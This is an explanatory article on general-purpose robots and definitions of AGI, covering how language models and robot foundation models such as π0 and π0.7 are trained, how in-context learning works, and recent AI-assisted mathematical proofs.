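# General-purpose robots and the technical obstacles to artificial general intelligence

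## Programmed robots, trained robots and what counts as general

A general-purpose robot can do a wide, open-ended range of physical tasks without being reprogrammed for each one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on whether it must also be able to walk, grip and carry. Several companies are now trying to build general-purpose robots with the method that produced chatbots. Instead of writing a program for each task, they train one large model on broad data and hope it can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers disagree about how far this method can go, partly because different writers use words such as "programmed" and "general" to mean different things.

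### Replayed motions and learned ones

An ordinary factory arm does not learn. An engineer types in a series of positions, or guides the arm through the job by hand while the controller records them, and the arm then repeats them. *π0* (2024), which introduced the robotics company Physical Intelligence's robot model of the same name, gives the typical example of repeating the same weld in the same spot on an assembly line. Even this takes a good deal of manual engineering, and it works because the rest of the factory delivers each part to the same place. Programmers can add sensors and rules for exceptions, such as stopping if a part is missing, but someone has to anticipate each exception.

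A robot that replays fixed motions can sometimes fold a single T-shirt that lies flat on a table, as Physical Intelligence notes. But a heap of clothes from the dryer can crumple in a practically endless number of ways, and a fixed series of movements works for almost none of them.

To handle the heap, a robot needs a policy, which is a learned function that turns sensor data, such as camera images, and an instruction into motor commands. π0 produces these commands up to 50 times a second. Because each command depends on a fresh image, the robot adjusts its movements when the shirt slips or a person tugs at it. The company found that its laundry robot could recover from several kinds of interference.

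Inside, a policy is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The model from which π0 started had 3 billion of them. Training sets their values. Suppose a person folds several hundred shirts by teleoperation, that is, by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer stores every camera image along with the movement the person made at that moment. The training program takes one stored image, runs it through the formula and compares the result with what the person did. Say the person moved the gripper 4 centimetres to the left and the formula gives 1 centimetre. The error is 3, and a common choice is to square it, which gives 9. Calculus then yields a slope for each parameter: how much the squared error would grow or shrink if that one number rose slightly. The whole set of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the direction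 that reduces the error. For a single parameter θ the rule is

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the error with respect to θ),

where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. After one step the formula might give 1.1 centimetres for that image instead of 1. In practice a step averages the error over many stored moments at once, and training repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Robot models often use a more elaborate measure of error than the squared distance, but the procedure is the same.

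No one writes a rule about sleeves. But training only pushes the policy to match the recordings, so a policy can match them well and still fail on a shirt with a different cut or in a room with different light. Engineers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift, and much of the debate about general-purpose robots is about how large a shift a policy can handle.

Training a robot on several hundred shirts would produce a shirt-folding specialist. With π0, Physical Intelligence is betting that broad training should come first. The company began with a model that had already learned from images and text on the web, trained it further on public robot datasets and its own recordings from eight different robots, and then fine-tuned it on high-quality laundry data. Fine-tuning means taking further gradient steps on an existing model with data for one particular task. In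 an uncut video, the fine-tuned robot empties a dryer, brings the clothes to a table and folds them into a stack. The company compares this with a person who picks up a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience. A large model that serves as the starting point for many tasks in this way is called a foundation model.

Learning is a different kind of generality from the universality of computers, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Given enough time and memory, any ordinary computer can run any program. The computer in a welding arm could therefore run a program for folding laundry, but nobody has managed to write an adequate one by hand. Training finds one by search. The trained parameters and the formula they belong to are together a program. People design the formula, choose the data and write the training procedure, but nobody writes the part of the program that folds. The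 universality of computers is poor evidence that general-purpose robots can be built, because a program for a task may exist without any feasible amount of training finding it. However, programmers' failure to write the rules by hand does not show that training will fail.

### Degrees of "never programmed for the task"

When a company announces that its robot did something "it was never programmed to do", the robot may have had a little help or a lot. For example, a robot asked to fold a fitted sheet may already have been trained on shirts and towels.

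| Kind of help | What the robot gets for the fitted sheet | Do its parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Dozens or hundreds of recordings of people folding fitted sheets, and further gradient steps on them | Yes |
| Few-shot | A few demonstrations in the model's input | Usually not |
| One-shot | One demonstration | Usually not |
| Coaching | Remarks from a person during the attempt, such as "tuck that corner into the other one" | Usually not |
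| Zero-shot | The command "fold the fitted sheet" and nothing else | No |

The step from fine-tuning to the rows below it matters most in practice. A robot that needs fine-tuning for every chore still needs people to prepare it for every chore. They no longer write code, but they collect recordings and run a training job, and an employer with two hundred different small tasks would pay for that two hundred times. Few-shot and one-shot systems mostly avoid the expense through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay as they were. (Some researchers also use "few-shot" for a short round of fine-tuning on a few examples, so the word alone does not settle the matter.)

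Coaching is harder to place on the scale. Five minutes of corrections can give a robot more information than a single silent demonstration, and the coach then deserves some of the credit for the folded sheet. How much depends on whether the coach names a goal ("fold it smaller") or spells out each movement.

Even "zero-shot" means only that a model got no further training for a task after its broad training, which may already have included similar work. Physical Intelligence tested the broadly trained π0 on clearing a table, which involves sorting dishes into one bin and rubbish into another. The model scored 0.97 out of 1 on an easier version and 0.88 on a harder one, with partial credit for partly cleared tables. But the training recordings included clearing dishes, and the company's own diagram labels the task "zero-shot in-distribution". The test therefore measured the model's ability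 to handle a new arrangement of dishes, but not its ability to do a kind of work absent from its training.

### Definitions of AGI, with and without a body

"General" is as hard to define as "programmed". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. One of the largest differences is whether AGI must include physical skill.

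OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify whether physical work counts. If it does, the total includes nursing, plumbing, cooking and warehouse work, and a system without a body would have to outperform humans at enough other work to make up for them. If only desk work counts, a chatbot with the right tools might qualify.

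Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind took a clearer position in *Levels of AGI*, which defines levels of performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI, for instance, would do better than half of skilled adults. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI, although a system might need a body to gain the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still placed existing systems one level below competent, at "emerging" AGI.

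The most detailed definition deliberately excludes physical abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To make this measurable, they drew on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They chose ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and weighted each at 10 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only those two scores, so there was no official score for newer models.

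Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skill and touch out of that total because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory and co-wrote the definition, had earlier listed sixteen broad abilities, including touch, smell and bodily movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the definition drops six physical or sensory ones. The test still refers to physical actions in places. The speed tests include moving a mouse pointer, and one sample question is which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, though a system can answer it correctly without being able to close one.

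Later frameworks have moved some way back towards the body. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind proposal, sort cognition into ten faculties and put control of "a body or robotic actuators" under the one they call generation, next to writing and speech. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. Touch, smell and the sense of temperature they set aside for now, while granting that a cooking or manufacturing robot could use all of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes much further and gives sensorimotor skill half of the whole score:

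generality = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

A system with full marks in every cognitive domain but no ability to move would score 0.5 on this formula. If it also had full marks in all ten of Hendrycks's domains, it would score 100 per cent under his definition and count as an AGI.

Whether broad training can lead to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires no physical skills, so a system could qualify without being able to control a robot, while a household robot that could not do algebra would fall short. A machine able to do almost any job would need both cognitive and physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues call something close to this "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of "Physical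 AGI", a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learns what it lacks without being redesigned for each task. Of these definitions, Physical AGI is the closest to what most people picture when they hear of a general-purpose robot.

The difference had public consequences in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man gave a definition or a test. It examined Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning between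 requests. These scores are good evidence about reasoning in new situations, but the environments exist only in software, so the scores bear on the definitions that leave out the body and hardly at all on Physical AGI.

### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers have long seen machines that reason well but handle laundry badly. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox generalizes this remark to say that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

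Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine the brain's machinery for these skills. People underrate how much this machinery does because it runs without conscious effort. He estimated that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. On this account, people find algebra difficult because their brains are poorly adapted to it, and an engineer starting from nothing may find a machine that does algebra easier to build than one that sees and grasps.

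The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputed both the paradox and the explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026). He points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers find neither sort interesting, and once they leave both out, the remaining tasks are bound to show the pattern Moravec described. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that machines can acquire easily, and cites AI's weakness in open-ended fields such as law and science. Results like Astra's have since weakened that second argument, but the point about selection still stands. The history of computer vision supports it, since vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply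 improved object recognition around 2012.

Moravec's paradox therefore describes AI's past more reliably than it predicts its future. Robotics may also lag for a simpler reason, a shortage of data. Language models could learn from a large part of the web, and Physical Intelligence notes that no comparable store of robot data exists. If that is the main reason, the gap should narrow as companies record more robot experience, though the recordings may help less than the companies hope if Moravec was right about how hard the problem is.

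Some researchers think broad training already lets machines do tasks nobody prepared them for, and expect more data and larger models to extend this to almost any job. Others hold that AGI is impossible because no mathematical model or computer program can reproduce what human intelligence does. A third group thinks AGI is possible but that current methods lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after deployment.

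## What language models show about learning tasks they were not built for

People who expect broad training to produce general-purpose robots usually cite language models as the precedent. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text, yet it can translate, write software and prove theorems, although no engineer built a translator or a theorem prover into it. How far this precedent applies to robots depends on why broad training worked for text.

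### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Like a robot's policy, a language model is a long formula with adjustable parameters, but it takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Given the text "The capital of Portugal is", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens, while a trained one might put 0.9 on "Lisbon" and divide the rest among words such as "the" and "located".

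The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gave "Lisbon" 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave "Lisbon" 0.01, the loss is 4.6. For a text of N tokens the training program averages these penalties:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1 to N,

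where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for all the parameters. Gradient steps lower L just as they lower the error of a shirt-folding policy. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

Predicting text well requires different skills for different texts. The best way to predict what follows "34 + 59 =" is to add the numbers, and the best way to predict what follows a French sentence and the words "in English:" is to translate the sentence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the culprit's name, where a good prediction requires following the plot.

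A short piece of mathematics makes the argument more exact. Over a large body of text, the average loss splits into two parts:

L = H + D.

H is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. For example, nobody can know for certain whether a stranger's next sentence will start with "I" or "We". D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match in every context. Training cannot change H. Any regularity the model has missed, whether in grammar, geography or arithmetic, adds to D, so learning it would lower the model's loss.

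Minimizing the training loss pushes a real model, with limited parameters and limited text, toward learning such skills but does not guarantee that it will. Suppose answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and learning to add would cut the loss on those tokens from 4.6 to 0.1. The average loss would then fall by only 0.000045, and a small model may reduce it more by using its parameters for something else. Larger models trained on more text can learn more of the skills that bring such small reductions, which probably explains part of why new skills appeared as models grew. Training also rewards matching what people wrote, including their mistakes, and a useful skill that leaves few traces in text does little to reduce the loss.

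### Following instructions and practising on checkable problems

After this training, a model continues text, which may not be what a user wants. Given "Write a polite letter to my landlord", it may continue with "Write a complaint to the council", as if the text were a list of school exercises. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, in which they fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses. They usually use the same loss formula but apply it only to the response tokens.

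The effect extends to kinds of instructions that were not in the tuning data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tuned a model on more than 60 language datasets, grouped by type of task. Before testing one type, they removed every dataset of that type from the tuning data. The tuned model still beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given any examples. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI also used human ratings to tune a model. People preferred the responses of their tuned model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of an untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Since a fairly small amount of tuning made such a difference, it probably made skills from the first stage of training easier to use rather than teaching most of them.

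Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model no longer needs a human answer to imitate. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and gradient steps make the tokens of successful attempts more probable. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, two correct attempts out of eight give an average reward of 0.25. In a common version of the method, each correct attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and these differences set the direction and size of the adjustment. If all eight attempts fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

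In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much reinforcement learning can add to a model trained to predict text. It trained the model on mathematics, programming and similar problems, with no human-written solutions to copy. The model's success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70. During training it also began to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own steps. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models with and without reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The models with it did better when given one attempt per problem, but the same models without it solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. At least in those models, much of the gain came from producing good answers more often rather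 than from finding answers that the models could not produce before.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Everything so far changes the parameters. In-context learning leaves them alone, and it is the ability that robot developers most want to reproduce. Take a prompt with two worked examples and an unfinished third:

3 → 6
5 → 10
8 →

Given only the prompt "8 →", a language model has little information about what should come next. Adding the line "3 → 6" before it narrows the possible rules to ones such as doubling or adding three, so 16 and 11 are both reasonable answers. A second line, "5 → 10", rules out adding three, and a capable model then puts most of its probability on 16. If a user changes the second line to "5 → 8", the same model with the same parameters should answer 11. If the user deletes the examples, the model again has little information about what should follow "8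 →".

Inside the model, the process runs in a fixed order. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through many layers. In each layer, components known as attention heads calculate how relevant every earlier position is to the current one and add information from the relevant positions to the current vector. By the last layer, the vector at the final arrow can therefore carry information about both worked examples. The model turns that vector into a score sᵢ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

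pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next token. What the model has "learned" about doubling exists only in the vectors it computed for this prompt.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) made this ability famous by introducing GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, and its developers tested it on dozens of tasks without fine-tuning it for any of them. On three-digit addition it got about 34 per cent right with no examples, 66 per cent with one and 80 per cent with dozens. A search of the training data found fewer than 1 per cent of the sums, and the model often failed to carry a one, which looks more like flawed calculation than recall. On five-digit addition it got only 9 per cent right.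 When it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Earlier models had occasionally shown the same ability, as the robotics company Generalist AI notes in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, but GPT-3 had it across a much wider range of tasks.

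### Why in-context learning works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes part of the mechanism that lets language models learn from their prompts. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Alpöge proved" and later "Alpöge" again, the head raises the probability of "proved". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head finds the earlier position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position into the prediction.

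Induction heads form quite suddenly, early in training, and at the same time models become much better at using earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues altered small models so that these heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, since 16 appears nowhere in the doubling prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and extracted a single vector from the middle of the calculation. When they inserted that vector into a run with no examples, the model performed the task with most of its usual accuracy. So a model can compress its examples into something like a description of the task. *Which Attention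 Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads, which do the copying, with the heads that carry such task descriptions. Across twelve models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the task-description heads, many of which had started out in training as induction heads.

A second explanation concerns what the model computes and not which parts compute it. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model behaves as if it were working out which of many familiar tasks it faces. Bayes' rule gives each candidate task a probability:

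p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × Π p(answerᵢ | questionᵢ, task).

Suppose that, before any examples, doubling and adding three each have probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.6 belongs to unknown patterns that would produce any particular answer with probability 0.05. After "3 → 6", multiplying each pattern's probability by its chance of producing that answer gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.03, so doubling and adding three each have a probability of about 0.47. After "5 → 10", the product for adding three is zero and the product for unknown patterns is 0.0015, so the probability of doubling rises above 0.99. Two examples are enough because doubling is already among the model's candidates. Xie and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, a good next-token predictor will infer patterns this way if each training document keeps to one hidden topic or style, and small models trained on artificial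 text of this kind did so.

If the theory is right, examples mostly identify a task the model already knows. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min, Lyu and colleagues, supports this by showing that models classified text almost as well with random answers in their examples as with correct ones. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues reversed the answers, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones followed it. Large models can therefore learn a rule that contradicts their training, though swapping two labels is very different from learning an unfamiliar kind of task.

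The training data may explain why these abilities arise. Ordinary text is bursty, meaning that a rare name can be absent from a thousand pages and then appear twenty times in one. A model can look up such a name earlier on the page more easily than it can memorize it in advance. Text also contains a few very common words and many rare ones. Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested the effect of these patterns in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) by training small models on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. When the characters came up evenly, the models stored the labels in their parameters and did not learn to use examples. They learned to take the label from earlier in the sequence when characters came in bursts and many were rare.

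These explanations fit together. Bursty data make it useful for a model to draw on its context, attention heads carry out the learning, and Bayes' rule roughly describes the result. All of them suggest that in-context learning depends on the training data, so a robot model's ability to learn this way may depend on its data too. Generalist AI hypothesizes that physical experience may be bursty and uneven in the same way, and that manual work is full of repeated cycles a model could learn to continue. The company has not tested either hypothesis.

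### New theorems and unreliable code

Language models have since gone far beyond adding three-digit numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a simple estimate.

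The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had used two separate tools to confirm that the code's final theorem correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.

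Claude had human help. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People cannot yet read the result as they would an ordinary proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026).

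Claude's part was larger in a second result, which Anthropic published on 2 December. The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, rules that transform vectors while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite, nonzero number of dimensions, every such operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

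According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and helped improve the writing of the five-page paper. Nine days earlier, Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem. The operator in Claude's proof is the limit of a series of operators built from ever larger finite blocks. OpenAI had kept its blocks separate, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block with small disturbances. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version from scratch. Three proof checkers accepted it, and the audit confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

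Neither proof existed when the models were trained, so no model could have retrieved either one from its training data. This shows that language models can do more than repeat answers people have already written down. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task, because operator theory and number theory have large written literatures. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof.

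Results on everyday research work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that the company's agents, language models that can run programs and act on a computer by themselves, had completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

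The two kinds of work are done at the same company and require overlapping knowledge, yet one success rate is three times the other. An employer therefore cannot infer from an excellent result in one area that a model will manage a routine job in another. A robot with similarly uneven abilities might assemble furniture perfectly but fail to load a dishwasher. The success rates may also overstate the agents' abilities, since researchers have little reason to give them jobs they expect them to fail.

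### From text to movement

Much of what works for language models also works for robots. Matching recorded movements is a single training objective, like predicting tokens, and it can cover folding, pouring and sweeping because predicting each movement well requires some grasp of the task in progress. Broad data help for the same reason as in text. Adaptation by prompt also seems to work, at least for short and simple tasks. Generalist AI has a robot model that can copy some of these tasks from one demonstration placed in its input.

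Robot recordings remain scarce, whereas people had already written GPT-3's training text for their own reasons. By the argument about D above, a robot policy cannot learn a regularity that hardly appears in its data, and the rarer the skill, the more recordings the policy needs.

Mistakes also cost more. A wrong token in a draft proof breaks nothing, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes the checker. Suppose it solves a problem on a quarter of its independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten is

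1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

A robot that fills a glass correctly a quarter of the time can also keep trying, but on average it will spill three glasses before it gets one right, and a spill can't be undone by restoring a backup. This is a problem in training as well as in use, because reinforcement learning needs failures to learn from. Developers can let a robot fail in simulation, but it then faces a distribution shift when it moves to a real kitchen. A language model with permission to delete files can also do real harm with a few tokens, but a programmer can usually give it a copy of the files to practise on.

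A robot also has little time to reason. Claude could work on a theorem for days, but a policy that sends 50 commands a second has a fiftieth of a second for each, and a slipping plate would fall before the robot finished a long chain of reasoning. Some designs use one model for slow planning and another for fast movement, which helps the robot choose its next chore but doesn't help it catch the plate.

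Language models show that broad training on one objective can produce skills nobody specifically trained, provided the data are plentiful and varied. Only trials with real robots can show how much physical data a robot would need for the same thing to happen, and whether companies can afford to record it.

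## Robots trained on broad data that attempt new tasks

Companies that build robot foundation models expect a broadly trained model to combine what it has learned to do tasks that nobody recorded, which researchers call compositional generalization. Language models already do this with text. For example, a model that can translate into French and write JSON, a common data format, can also write a French translation in JSON. The companies say that real robots are starting to do the same. A robot that can pull out drawers and pick up vegetables might manage to put a potato into an air fryer.

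Physical Intelligence has argued in detail for training robots on broad data, using π0.7, a model it released in April 2026. Vedder, who helped develop π0.7, gives a more general argument for the approach in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He expects robot learning to develop as language models did, first by imitating very large datasets and then through reinforcement learning in simulation. In his account, language models kept improving with more data, rather than just memorizing it, because almost every new web page contained something new. Robot developers have to find that variety elsewhere, and much of π0.7's design serves to make use of recordings that other developers would discard.

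### From RT-2 to π0.7

In July 2023 Google announced RT-2. Its researchers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to output robot movements as tokens, the same way it output words. The robot could then use knowledge from the web to decide what to do. When a researcher told it to move a drink can to Taylor Swift, it could push the can to her photograph, although she appeared in none of the robot recordings. Lee (2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*.

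No single laboratory had many robot recordings, so in October 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled theirs in Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A robot's embodiment is the particular body that a policy controls, including its arms, hands, sensors and dimensions. Models trained on the pooled data often did better on a given robot than models trained only on that robot's data.

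Physical Intelligence combined the two ideas in π0 (2024), and in 2025 its successor π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from the training data. These models coped with new objects and new rooms. But *π0.7*, the paper on a newer model, reports that earlier systems of this type could not solve new tasks and, without fine-tuning, often struggled even with instructions they had been trained on.

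Robot models become outdated quickly. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), nine of the top ten policies in its index in November had been released within the previous three months, and general language models held the first two places. π0.7's success rates are therefore a poor guide to what the best robot models can do now. Its experiments are still useful because Physical Intelligence also trained versions of the model without certain kinds of data, which helps explain where its abilities come from.

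### How a vision-language-action model produces a movement

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and puts out robot movements. It has about 5 billion parameters, divided between a large backbone, which interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert", which produces the movements.

The model receives images from up to four cameras on the robot: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing backwards. It can also use up to six frames per camera from the past few seconds, which helps it track details such as which mug the robot has already moved. It also receives the position of every joint from sensors, and the instruction as text.

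The backbone is a vision-language model that started as Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Before it controlled a robot, it had learned from web data what a peeler looks like and what it's called. It turns all its inputs into vectors, as a language model does with text, and attention can connect the word "peeler" to the part of the image that shows one.

The action expert, a transformer with 860 million parameters, reads the backbone's vectors and produces the next 50 movements, which would last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model prepares a new set from newer images. The model therefore has to finish a calculation only two or three times a second. Each calculation takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, depending on how many inputs the model uses.

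To produce the movements, the action expert uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plan in several small steps. During training, the program takes a recorded movement a, draws a random number ε and mixes the two:

x = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × a,

where τ is between 0 (only noise) and 1 (only the recorded movement). The action expert receives x and τ along with the backbone's vectors, and estimates the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, which is a − ε. If its estimate is v, then

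error = (v − (a − ε))².

Suppose the person moved the gripper 4 centimetres to the left and the random number is −1. The correct direction is then 4 − (−1) = 5. A working robot has no recorded movement to aim for, so the model draws a random number and follows its own estimates in five steps, each covering a fifth of the estimated distance. With perfect estimates, it would go from −1 to 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 4. The real model does this for every joint and all 50 movements at once.

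Starting from random noise helps when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose half the recorded movements pass 4 centimetres to the left of a cup and half pass 4 centimetres to the right. A model trained with squared error to predict the movement directly does best by predicting the average, an offset of 0, which sends the robot into the cup and knocks it over. With flow matching, some random starting numbers lead to the left and others to the right.

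Ai and colleagues write the overall training objective as a probability to maximize:

maximize over θ: E_D [ log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, Cₜ; θ) ].

Here θ again stands for the parameters, E_D is the average over the dataset D, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded movements. Those movements, from time t to t + h, are aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ. The recent camera images and joint positions are oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, and Cₜ is the context, meaning the instruction and anything else in the prompt. Apart from the minus sign, the formula has the same form as a language model's loss, with a run of movements in place of the next token. Flow matching does not calculate π exactly, but lowering its squared error raises an approximate lower bound on π.

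The backbone learns to predict the same movements, but coded as tokens. Training blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, so the backbone learns only from the steadier token loss.

### Learning from good, poor and failed recordings

Developers can safely mix recordings of a robot passing the cup on the left with recordings of it passing on the right, because both ways work. Mixing skilled and clumsy recordings is riskier, so developers often filter their data by hand. Physical Intelligence kept slow demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of its earlier models at work, and added videos of people doing everyday tasks. Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a mixture in the ordinary way averages the different behaviours and performs poorly.

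Flow matching does not solve this problem, because it reproduces the mixture in the data. If m is the quality of an episode, a policy that knows nothing about quality learns

π(a | o) = Σ p(m | o) × π(a | o, m), summed over all values of m.

Suppose 70 per cent of the recordings are good, and a policy that copied only those would grasp a shirt correctly 95 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent are poor, and a policy that copied only those would succeed 20 per cent of the time. A policy that copies both in proportion then succeeds in about 73 per cent of its attempts (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.73). If the model learns the two kinds of behaviour under separate labels, the user can ask for the good kind and get 95 per cent.

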